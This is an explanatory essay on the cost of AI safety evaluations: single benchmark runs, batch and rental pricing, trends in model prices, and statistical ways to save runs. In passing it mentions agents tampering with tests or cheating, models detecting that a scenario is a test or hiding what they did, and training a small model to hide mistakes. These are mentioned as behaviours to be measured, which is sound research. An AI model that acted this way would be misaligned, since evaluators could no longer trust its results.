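Wang and colleagues ran each model once because OSWorld, the earlier benchmark on which theirs is based, did the same. They believe OSWorld's creators chose single runs because a pass could cost thousands of dollars per model and because, with more than 300 independent tasks, they didn't expect the score to vary much between passes. This is another team's interpretation, so it is weak evidence of the creators' reasons.

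The first reason applies to only some of the models. Five passes would cost about $14,600 with GPT-5.6 Sol but $780 with GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding grading. The second reason is doubtful when models have similar scores. If these agents' scores vary as much between passes as those of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation on 305 tasks would be about 1.9 points. Six of the models on OSWorld-Pro scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, so another pass could easily put them in a different order.

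The paper still draws conclusions from some of these differences. For instance, it counts Claude Sonnet 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 (76.4% to 75.7%, a difference of two tasks) as evidence that larger models don't always do better. The single pass is enough to support the paper's larger contrasts, such as the gap of more than 20 points between the best model and the best open-weight one.

Wang and colleagues were more careful with their grader. They ran early versions of the grading three times and found that the average agreement score varied by no more than 0.6% before deciding to grade only once to save money. They could have afforded the same kind of check for at least one agent, since two more passes with Luna would have cost about $310, plus $500 for grading.

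Feng and colleagues also ran their evaluation once. They attribute their missing error bars to the "prohibitive computational cost" of testing ten models on 1,295 questions, but they report that the whole evaluation cost about $350. Five passes would presumably have cost about $1,750. They cite SWE-bench as a precedent for reporting single runs, and they set the temperature to 0 where they could, which reduces variation between agent runs but doesn't remove it.

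The researchers could also have given error bars without paying for more runs. With 1,295 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 1.4 points, so an ordinary 95% interval would be no wider than ±2.7 points. That interval would be too narrow if many questions depend on the same few concepts, which is likely because the researchers found that false claims cluster around a small number of concepts. They could have allowed for this by grouping questions by concept, which would have used no extra tokens.

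The word "prohibitive" can be read more charitably. The $350 may leave out the researchers' time, and some of the open-weight models ran on local machines whose full cost is hard to count. The study also included a much more expensive analysis, in which several agents edited a failed run, corrected a false claim and continued from there to see whether the answer changed. The researchers say the cost restricted them to a sample of 141 failures. "Prohibitive" is a fair description of repeating that analysis for every failure, but it doesn't explain why the simple accuracy scores have no intervals.

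The cost of repeats is a much better explanation for HAL, because seven more passes would have added $280,000. Hugging Face reports that the team has since paused tests of new models to work on reliability. Convention probably matters too. When well-known benchmarks report single runs, later groups have to do the same to compare scores, and reviewers are unlikely to object.

### What runs out before the money

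Some researchers think that other shortages, such as a lack of long tasks, limit safety research before the price of tokens does. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent solves three of those five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 15% to 95%. Repeating the same five tasks would reveal little about how the agent would do on others of that length. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

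Cheap studies can also have too few scenarios. Chun and Elkins calculate that their 14,618 pooled responses are enough to detect a change of 2.2 points, but the responses come from only nine scenarios. They found no sign that the effect differed between scenarios, though they note that nine are too few to rule it out and recommend at least 20. At their average cost, running 11 more would add about $6.50.

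Writing the scenarios takes much more effort. Each one needs a correct answer that follows from stated rules and an emotional story that contains no relevant evidence. When the researchers added five immigration cases, they had to exclude rules with hardship exceptions, because under those rules a sad story could legitimately change the decision. The remaining cases went through manual legal review.

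In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Spending more on tokens could buy more runs on the same two questions, but a third case needs another unpublished paper and an author willing to share it and assess the agent's work.

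Human baselines, meaning results from people on the same tasks, are also scarce. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with experts on seven research-engineering problems, with a limit of eight hours each. Its baseline uses 71 attempts by experts. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the 568 hours of work would cost about $68,000 at $120 an hour, the figure Ord used for METR's engineers. The processors for one pass by an agent cost between $140 and $840. METR only has to collect the baseline once, but an independent group with a new set of tasks would have to collect its own.

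Chun and Elkins didn't test people on the scenarios they gave their models. They report that emotional framing affects people about 100 times as much as it affected the models, but the human figures come from earlier studies that used different situations. They say the most important next step is to test people on the same scenarios. Nobody rated how emotional the stories were either, so the stories may not have been very moving, and more model calls wouldn't settle that.

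Staff time is often the largest expense when researchers need human labels. For OSWorld-Pro, 25 annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours on labeling, with each task taking between 5 and 20 hours. At any wage above about $2.56 an hour, that labor would cost more than the $12,800 spent on all the model runs. Human labels are a one-time cost because a grader model can score later agents, but every new agent needs its own runs. A group that tests many expensive models would eventually spend more on tokens than on labels.

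University groups often rely on unpaid help for this work. Kuroki and colleagues collected about 8,600 scores from grader models, but two unpaid human experts from the same laboratory checked only 60 of the 1,200 traces, on two of the four reasoning steps. Their ratings supported the graders on one step, but the evidence for the other was less consistent. Six checked traces per agent were too few to show whether the graders were less accurate for some agents than for others.

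Human attention also matters because some errors don't shrink with more runs. Hugging Face notes that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, because those tasks require no changes. HAL's team found leaked data in one τ-bench scaffold and removed it in December 2025. On two other benchmarks, about 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment. Running a faulty task eight times would reduce random variation in the score without correcting the fault, and researchers have to read the logs to find it.

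Limited access to models has also restricted this research. Chun and Elkins had registered a plan to test more base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, but couldn't carry it out because providers withdrew the models. Wang and colleagues needed a grader that could read hundreds of screenshots in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large, so the researchers couldn't check the results with a grader from another company.

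Tokens can still be expensive despite these shortages. A group running a short-answer audit can afford all the calls it needs and then run out of scenarios, while a group replicating papers with agents may run out of money before it finishes the 20 papers available. The shortage of long tasks also keeps some bills down for now, because a group that obtained 50 new 16-hour tasks would have to pay to run them.

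### Credits and grants as a yardstick

Many independent researchers pay for model use with free credits from AI companies or with small grants. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits. Small grants commonly range from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of thousands. The table shows how many runs $1,000 and $20,000 would buy at the prices in this section.

| Kind of run | Cost per run | $1,000 | $20,000 |
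|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, as in the Kenyon audit | 0.03 cents | 3.1 million | 62 million |
| Biomedical question with search tools | 2.7 cents | 37,000 | 740,000 |
| Average HAL run | $1.84 | 543 | 10,870 |
| OSWorld-Pro task with GPT-5.6 Sol | $9.56 | 104 | 2,092 |
| PaperBench paper with o1 | $475 | 2 | 42 |

A $1,000 credit is plenty for the first two kinds of study. For computer-use tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would pay for 52 runs in each of two conditions, enough to detect a difference of about 27 points. A $20,000 grant would lower the detectable difference to about 6 points if every run could use a different task, but OSWorld-Pro has only 305 tasks. For PaperBench, the credit would pay for two papers and the grant for two passes through the full benchmark. Credits can't pay annotators or experts, so they don't address most of the shortages described above.

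Credits from the company whose model is being tested also raise a worry about independence. Even if the company never interferes, a group that will need more credits next year may avoid the questions most likely to embarrass it, or soften how it describes a bad result, and readers can't see the experiments the group chose not to run. Credits also work only on one company's models, so a comparison between companies may have more runs, and better evidence, for the donor's models.

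Credits also matter more to a small group than to the company providing them. At the average ratio of serving costs to revenue in Anthropic's share-sale filing, $1,000 in credits would cost the company about $150 to provide, but a small group may be unable to run a study without them. Disclosing the credits lets readers take the relationship into account. A group can further protect itself by publishing its study design before applying and by keeping enough of its own money to finish the main comparison if the company doesn't renew the credits.

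## Paying less for each token

A group that pays its own bill can spend less on the same number of tokens by accepting a delay, running an open-weight model on a rented machine, or switching to a cheaper model. The delay hardly affects the results. Switching models saves the most, but it changes what the study is about.

### Discounts for accepting a delay

In batch processing, the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists every token at half the usual price. Most batches finish within an hour, and any request that hasn't reached the model after 24 hours expires without charge. OpenAI also halves its prices for batches, including for GPT-6 Astra. The discount hasn't changed for two years. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic* that OpenAI and Google were already offering 50% off when Anthropic introduced batches in October 2024.

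Batches suit single answers because no request depends on another. In an earlier example, 3,000 Opus 5.5 answers with reasoning cost $673, including grading. With batches, they would cost about $336. One batch can hold 100,000 requests, so the study needs one for the answers and another for the grading. The study would usually finish in about two hours, and in two days at worst. Finished agent transcripts can also be graded in a batch, which would cut the cost of grading 3,000 long runs from $1,230 to $615.

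Using the batch discount does little to compromise the research, since the same model answers the same prompts. The main risk is that a faulty prompt spoils thousands of answers before anyone reads one, so researchers should try a few ordinary calls first. They can resubmit expired requests without biasing the results, because those requests never reached the model. Batches also help with very long reasoning. Anthropic lets several models, including Opus 5, write up to 300,000 tokens in a batch request instead of the usual 128,000, so fewer runs hit the limit before they produce an answer.

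Small groups may be unable to submit all their batch requests at once. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI limits its lowest paid tier to 1.5 million tokens in the batch queue, enough for seven transcripts of 205,000 tokens. The limit for its highest tier is 15 billion. Customers reach higher tiers by spending more, so the groups with the least money wait longest for their results.

Batches work badly for agents, because each turn depends on the result of the one before. A 100-turn run needs 100 batches in sequence, which takes about four days at an hour per batch and more than three months at 24 hours per batch. A group could put all its agents' first turns in one batch, their second turns in the next, and so on, but each run would still take just as long.

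The delay also interferes with prompt caching, because the stored text can expire before the next request runs. Anthropic reports that batch customers typically find 30% to 98% of the text they hoped to reuse still in the cache. The table applies different rates to the earlier example of a 100-turn run on Opus 5.5, with five-minute caching.

| Method | Repeated input found in cache | Cost per run |
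|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 100% | $4.05 |
| Batches | 98% | $2.52 |
| Batches | 90% | $4.47 |
| Batches | 30% | $19.16 |

Batching saves money here only if more than about 92% of the repeated input is read from the cache. A share that high is unlikely when a turn takes an hour and the cache expires after five minutes.

An agent that uses only tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution, can still get the batch discount, because Anthropic runs the model and its tools in a loop within a single batch request. A study of how agents answer questions from web searches could qualify, but one that places an agent in a simulated office generally couldn't, because the researcher's own software has to carry out each action and return the result.

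OpenAI sells another discounted service, called Flex, that fits agents better. Classmethod's *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing* explains that the customer still sends one request at a time and waits for the reply, but pays the batch price. The 100-turn run on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $7.60 instead of $15.23. Replies are slower, and OpenAI warns that the service is sometimes unavailable, so the scaffold has to retry failed requests. It is also better to limit these runs by tokens or turns than by hours, because slower replies would leave the agent fewer turns within, say, a ten-hour limit, and it might look less capable than it is.

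### Renting a machine

A group that studies an open-weight model can rent a machine by the hour and run the model itself. The price per token then depends on how fast the machine writes and how much of the time it has work to do:

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use) × 1,000,000

Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens per second across all the runs it handles at once.

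| Share of time in use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.11 |
| 50% | $2.22 |
| 20% | $5.56 |
| 5% | $22.22 |

At 5% use, these tokens cost more than output from Opus 5.5. Even at 100%, they cost nearly twice the $0.60 that Peng and colleagues paid a provider for output from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. To match that price, the machine would have to generate about 9,300 tokens per second continuously.

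Hosted open-weight models are cheap partly because any company can offer them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore expect prices for these models to stay close to the cost of the processors. A provider can also keep its machines busy with work from many customers, while a research group's machine sits idle whenever the researchers stop to read results or fix the scaffold.

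The 3,000 modest agent runs from the first section would cost about $200 through a provider of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They produce 150 million output tokens, which the example machine would generate in a little over eight hours, for $167. It would need more time to read the 750 million input tokens. Renting would be competitive if the group returned the machine the same day, but keeping it for five days while getting the experiment working would cost $2,400.

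Long agent runs make renting more expensive still, because they reduce the number of tokens the machine can write per second. To write each new token, a model uses stored attention data for every earlier token in its context. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, has 64 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At 16-bit precision, or 2 bytes per number, the memory for one token is:

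2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB

A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 26 GB.

Suppose the machine has 160 GB of memory and the model's weights take up about 66 GB. The remaining 94 GB can hold 36 runs with 10,000 tokens of context each, but only 3 runs with 100,000. At every step, the machine reads the weights and the runs' stored data from memory and writes one token for each run. Its memory is nearly full in both cases, so it reads a similar amount per step, but it produces 36 tokens with the shorter contexts and only 3 with the longer ones. If reading from memory is the bottleneck, as it usually is, total speed falls by a factor of about 11. The same slowdown would raise the cost of the always-busy $20 machine from $1.11 to about $12 per million tokens.

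Software can recover some of this speed by storing the data at lower precision, or by keeping a single copy of text that many runs share. Sharing helps a lot when a researcher samples one prompt thousands of times, but much less with agents, whose histories differ after the first few turns. Hosted models are especially good value for long agent runs when the provider charges the same price per token at any context length.

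Renting a machine is cheaper than paying a hosted price per token when the machine stays busy and the hosted price is high. The break-even level of use is the machine's cost per token at full use divided by the hosted price. At a hosted price of $3 per million tokens, the example machine breaks even at 37% use. A university that already owns suitable processors has a much easier decision, because it pays for little more than electricity.

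Control over the model is often the better reason to run it oneself. Hosted services generally don't let users steer a model's internal activations, and many don't let them resume a reasoning trace partway through. A provider may also serve compressed weights, which can change the model's behavior. It may also stop offering the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that some models became more expensive over time, generally because the cheap platforms had dropped them. A group that keeps its own copy of the weights can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

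### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Switching to a cheaper model usually saves far more than getting a batch discount or renting a machine, and the saving grows as new models come out. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by combining Epoch AI's records of token use on three benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They excluded any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell among the rest.

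| Benchmark | Data points | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They put the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents, where the interval includes no fall at all. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

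Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much. The trend for top-scoring models is less certain because it is based on only five to seven record-setting data points per benchmark.

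If both trends continued at these rates, a study that costs a research group $6,000 this year would cost $600 to $1,200 to repeat next year with a model that scores the same. Repeating it with next year's best model would cost $18,000 to $108,000.

Cottier points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a new AI capability is expensive to use when it first appears, but many more people can afford it soon afterwards. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing of the best reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year. If nobody pays for those tests, society may have little warning of what cheap models will soon be able to do. So a safety group that waits for prices to fall can save most of its budget, but its results may arrive when the capability is already in wide use.

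Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to an essay by Ord, is more optimistic. It argues that high costs at launch don't last, because smaller models catch up with larger ones, newer models need fewer tokens, and chips improve. For example, to reach 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over the eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

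In September, a larger analysis by Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by an average of 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for $0.0004 per question, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes as a 725-fold decline.

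The fall may be slowing. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, its account of the Epoch AI report, that costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66% per quarter at first but by only 32% after two years. A 32% quarterly fall is a little under fivefold a year, close to the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours with tools.

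### Why the savings may not reach a safety study

These trends follow the cheapest way to reach a score, whichever model that is, so a group that has to keep testing one particular model saves much less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices to measure changes between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model's own price per token fell by only 7% a year, while the estimated price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

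The whole difference came from new models, which offered more capability at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Existing models barely got cheaper, and an older model can cost more than its successor. Anthropic's batch price for a million output tokens is $37.50 on Claude Opus 4.1, which is now available only through other companies' cloud services, and $12.50 on Opus 5. Adding an old model to a study, perhaps to see whether a behavior has become more common, may therefore cost more than adding a new one.

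Zhu's estimate of 40% a year is also far smaller than Roodman's 13-fold fall, or 92% a year. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score and counted the savings from shorter answers, while Zhu estimated how list prices per token relate to capability across the whole market. Zhu's estimate is uncertain too, ranging from 29% to 59% a year depending on how he handled errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks he used. He found no fall between January and July 2026.

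The price of a completed task would be more useful for planning a study than the price of a token, because it accounts for how much a model writes. Zhu reported a result for the price of completed tasks in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November version of his paper. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from that summer, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. His three remaining estimates range from a 38% annual fall to a 120% annual rise, and each is compatible with no change. His data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute Roodman's finding.

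### Whether a cheaper model can stand in

To apply a result from a cheap model to a frontier model, a researcher has to show that the two behave alike in the relevant way. Matching benchmark scores are poor evidence for this. Epoch AI acknowledges that models trained heavily on a larger model's outputs seem more brittle overall and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Zhu found that scores on six of the nine benchmarks he could check varied by release year in a way that suggests some models had seen the questions in training.

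Models of nearly the same size can also behave very differently. When Angell and colleagues sampled responses repeatedly, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to about four times as many requests as Olmo 3 7B. Someone who tested only one of these models could badly misjudge the other, and a frontier model differs from both in many more ways than they differ from each other.

Checking that a result transfers can cost as much as studying the frontier model directly. Suppose a warning reduces cheating by 20 points on a cheap model, and a researcher wants to know whether its effect on a frontier model is within about 10 points of that. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is:

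standard error = √(0.5 ÷ n_cheap + 0.5 ÷ n_frontier)

Here n is the number of runs per condition on each model, and all the cheating rates are near 50%. Even if the cheap model's effect were known perfectly, detecting a 10-point discrepancy with 80% power would take about 390 frontier runs in each condition. Detecting a 10-point effect on the frontier model without using the cheap one would take the same number. At $2 per run, the 780 frontier runs cost about $1,560 either way.

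Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had little effect on their main set of mostly cheap models, but they got too few valid answers from reasoning models to tell whether the same was true of them.

A cheap model saves more when a researcher has many conditions to choose from. Testing 20 versions of a prompt with 390 runs each would cost $15,600 on a frontier model at $2 per run. The same test would cost about $530 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at about 7 cents per run. The researcher could then test the most promising version and a baseline on the frontier model for $1,560, bringing the total to about $2,100. The final comparison uses only runs on the frontier model, so its result doesn't depend on the two models being alike.

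The cheap model may screen out the wrong prompts. A weaker model may be unable to detect that a scenario is a test or to hide what it did. Every version of the prompt would then look harmless, including one that would make the frontier model misbehave. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending a few randomly chosen versions to the frontier model, regardless of the cheap model's results. If prompts that had no effect on the cheap model strongly affect the frontier model, the screening isn't working.

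Some uses of a cheap model don't require it to resemble a frontier model. A researcher can use it to find bugs in the scaffold, check that a task has a solution, or see how long the transcripts the grader has to read will be. A researcher can also use it to show that a behavior is possible, for example that a certain kind of training can teach a small model to hide its mistakes, although this doesn't measure how often a frontier model would do the same.

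## Getting the same precision from fewer runs

After choosing a model and finding the lowest price for it, a group can still cut costs by dropping tasks, ending a comparison early, replacing some expensive measurements with cheap ones, or reusing other people's runs. The savings range from almost nothing to more than 99%. They are largest for tests made of thousands of short questions and much smaller for long agent tasks and rare behaviors, which are the most expensive things safety researchers study.

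### Choosing a subset of tasks

If every agent solves a task, or none does, the task can't show which agent is better. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this idea precise. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty d, and the probability of success depends on the gap between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The information one attempt provides about the agent's ability is then p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, half that when p is about 15% or 85%, and less than 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%. A researcher who only wants to rank agents can therefore drop very easy and very hard tasks and lose little information.

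Using fewer questions made question benchmarks much cheaper to run. HELM, a Stanford benchmark with 42 scenarios, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. According to Hugging Face, later researchers got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. The tinyBenchmarks project used item response theory to cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

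*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests a simple version on agents, using published results from eight benchmarks. It keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, then checks whether those tasks rank other agents in the same order as the full benchmark. The last column below shows the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) for agents whose scaffold was not used in choosing the tasks.

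| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Median saving per agent | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | $189 | 0.91 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | $70 | 0.93 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | $95 | 0.90 |
| τ-bench (airline) | 50 | 28 | $10 | 0.96 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | $44 | 0.91 |

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper to run. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Random subsets of the same size are riskier. On Online Mind2Web, their rank correlation averaged 0.81 and fell as low as 0.54.

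Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much, partly because they are already small. Even the shortened MMLU has 100 questions, twice the number of tasks in the full SWE-bench Verified Mini. Each agent task is also a long run with its own random variation, and most of the results Ndzomga used came from a single run per task. A new scaffold can change which tasks are hard, so old pass rates are a weaker guide. Results on different tasks in the same benchmark were also only weakly correlated, with averages between 0.03 and 0.30, so one task can't stand in for many others.

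A high rank correlation can hide mistakes about similar agents. Even the best selection method for each benchmark put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order when the scaffold was new. Those pairs were probably agents with similar scores, which researchers would most want to compare. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* replayed completed benchmarks to find the share of tasks needed to identify the higher-scoring agent in a pair, with at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite didn't meet the standard even at 95%, though it needed fewer tasks to determine whether one agent led by more than 5 points.

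The filter also needs full results from 5 to 15 agents before it works well. Published results can supply them for an established benchmark but not for scenarios a group has just written. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific coding test, were of middling difficulty, which was too few to rank agents. A large jump in agents' ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy, and someone then has to run the full benchmark again.

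Safety researchers usually need the rate of a behavior, and a subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly can still distort their rates badly. Suppose agent A tampers with its tests in 50% of runs on 20 tempting tasks and 2% of runs on 80 others, while agent B does so in 30% and 1%. Their overall rates are 11.6% and 6.8%. A filter that keeps only the tempting tasks gives 50% and 30%, which ranks the agents correctly but overstates both rates more than fourfold. If an agent tampers in 5% of runs on every task, the filter leaves no tasks.

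Ndzomga advises researchers who run a reduced set of tasks to report only rankings. A group that needs the rate can sample a known share of each kind of task and weight the results. In the example, it could run all 20 tempting tasks and a random 20 of the other 80, counting each result from the random 20 four times. This takes 40 tasks instead of 100, and the estimate is still correct on average, although noisier.

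### Dividing runs between tasks and repeats

Once the tasks are fixed, a group can save runs by repeating only some of the tasks. The design by Cheng and colleagues discussed earlier repeats a random quarter of them. On 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, its intervals were a median 30.6% narrower than those from the same number of runs picked at random.

The design needed a median of 1,100 outputs to get an interval 4 points wide, while random picking needed 1,760. In an earlier example, an Opus 5.5 answer with reasoning and grading cost 22 cents. At that price, using 660 fewer outputs saves about $150 per model.

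The gain depends on repeated runs of a task usually giving the same result. Agents' results often vary between runs, and a strict budget has to reserve enough money for every run to reach its maximum length. When Cheng and colleagues applied the method to sequences of up to two agent runs, its intervals were narrower than those from random picking in only 6 of 144 conditions. Skipping some tasks to pay for more repeats also made the intervals 29% to 35% wider on LiveCodeBench. The method therefore suits short answers with consistent results, which are already the cheapest to collect.

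### Stopping when the answer is clear

Researchers can also decide how many runs to make as the results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of runs, it calculates a 97% interval for the success rate and stops when the interval is narrower than a width set in advance. As a fallback, it stops when more runs barely narrow the interval.

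Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, each with about 200 items, ten planned runs per item and a target width of 5 points. The program removed 57% to 97% of the runs, and scores changed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Tests with continuous scores needed as few as 54 of the 2,000 runs, because each score contains more information than a pass or a fail. On pass-or-fail tests, the program removed 59% to 84% of the runs. All the tests used fairly short outputs from older models such as GPT-4o, and a plan with fewer runs per item would leave fewer to remove.

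The program's intervals are sometimes wider than its target. On a science test where GPT-4o scored about 50%, a saving of 59% would leave about 810 runs. A 97% interval from that many pass-or-fail results is at least 7.6 percentage points wide, so the program probably stopped under its fallback rule. Its intervals can also contain the true rate less often than they should. In one set of simulations, they did so only about 80% of the time instead of 94%. Researchers also have to randomize the order of the tasks, or an early stop may leave out the hard ones.

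Rare behaviors need extra caution because the interval narrows quickly when no run shows the behavior. A simple binomial calculation gives a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide after about 70 runs without an occurrence. When the measured rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width, which raises the requirement to about 350 runs. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs would still have a 70% chance of never appearing in those 350 runs.

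It is much more dangerous to keep checking a comparison and stop as soon as it becomes statistically significant. Suppose a warning has no effect on cheating. A researcher adds 100 runs to each condition, checks whether p is below 0.05, and adds another 100 to each if it isn't. Every check is another opportunity for a false positive. The table shows the total risk of a false positive for equally spaced checks, and the stricter threshold that would keep that risk at 5% if used at every check.

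| Number of checks | Chance of a false positive | Threshold that keeps it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.008 |

With no limit on the number of checks, the researcher would eventually find a "significant" effect of any useless warning.

A plan that fixes the checks and the threshold in advance avoids this and can still save money. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes 385 runs per condition with a single check at the end, or $7,700 at $10 per run. With five checks at the stricter threshold, the group must budget for up to 473 runs per condition, or about $9,500. If the true difference is 10 points, it will stop early often enough to spend about $6,200 on average. If the difference is 15 points, it will spend about half of what the single-check plan costs. If there is no difference, it will spend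 about $9,200 because it will nearly always go to the end, so groups that mostly find nothing will spend more with this method.

Stopping on significance also exaggerates the effect, much as small studies do, because a lucky early result is more likely to end the study. A rule based on the width of the interval largely avoids both problems, because the width barely depends on which condition is ahead. Pilditch also notes that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule. That holds if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, but it doesn't limit how often a group that stops at a favorable moment will report an effect that doesn't exist.

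### Using cheap measurements to correct costly ones

Researchers can sometimes measure every run cheaply and only a few of them well. For example, a grader model might score 2,000 transcripts while a person reads 200 of them. If the grader flags more of the 200 than it does of the full set, the 200 were probably an unusually bad sample, and the researcher can adjust the human result downward:

adjusted mean = mean of costly scores − β × (mean of cheap scores on the same runs − mean of cheap scores on all runs)

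Statisticians call the cheap score a control variate. The best value of β is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the cheap one. If the number of cheap scores is very large, the variance of the adjusted mean is:

variance = (variance of one costly score ÷ n) × (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of costly scores and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of score. With ρ = 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of its original size, so 200 costly scores give the same precision as about 390 would otherwise. With ρ = 0.3 they match only 220, and with ρ = 0.9 they match more than 1,000.

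The gain is slightly smaller when the number of cheap grader scores is limited. Suppose each human reading costs $10 and each grader score costs 10 cents. With ρ = 0.7, the 200 readings and 2,000 grader scores cost $2,200 and are as precise as 358 readings, which would cost $3,580. If each grader score cost $2, the same plan would cost $6,000, more than the 358 readings.

The method also corrects for a biased grader. If the grader flags twice as many runs as it should, it does so in both groups the formula compares, and the human scores still set the level of the final estimate. The correction works only if the researcher chooses the runs for human reading at random.

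Rare behaviors again benefit least. Suppose a grader catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If the behavior occurs in 10% of runs, the correlation between the grader's flags and the truth is 0.95, and the variance falls by about 91%. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, wrong flags outnumber real cases by ten to one, so the correlation drops to 0.3 and the variance falls by only 9%.

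Using a cheap model's runs to correct an expensive model's runs works less well than using a cheap grader. The two models' results may vary across tasks in similar ways, but each run also has its own random variation. In the example from Miller used earlier, only a third of the variance lies between tasks, so even knowing the expensive model's exact success rate on every task would cut the variance by only a third. If a cheap model had the same success rate on every task, its single runs would have a correlation of one third with the expensive model's runs, which would cut the variance by 11%. A correlation of 0.7 is realistic when both scores describe the same transcript, but not when they come from separate runs.

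### Making each run shorter

Stopping failing runs early could save money for other work, but the evidence so far suggests that nobody can reliably tell which runs to stop. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models and statistical methods could forecast a research agent's later scores from the first 5% to 20% of its run. On 47 tasks, no method did better than assuming that the agent's best score so far would never improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was about 11% larger than the error from that assumption, though the difference could be due to chance. An agent's best score tends to stay flat for long stretches and then jump, and the models predicted gains that didn't happen.

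GPT-5.6 Sol saw the first 20% of every run on 100 tasks and ranked the tasks by how much agents would still improve. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true order, and Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking improved as the number of runs per task rose from two to eight. A group could therefore start a few runs on each task and spend the rest of its budget on the tasks where it expects the most improvement. This would help it find the best an agent can do, but would bias an estimate of average performance.

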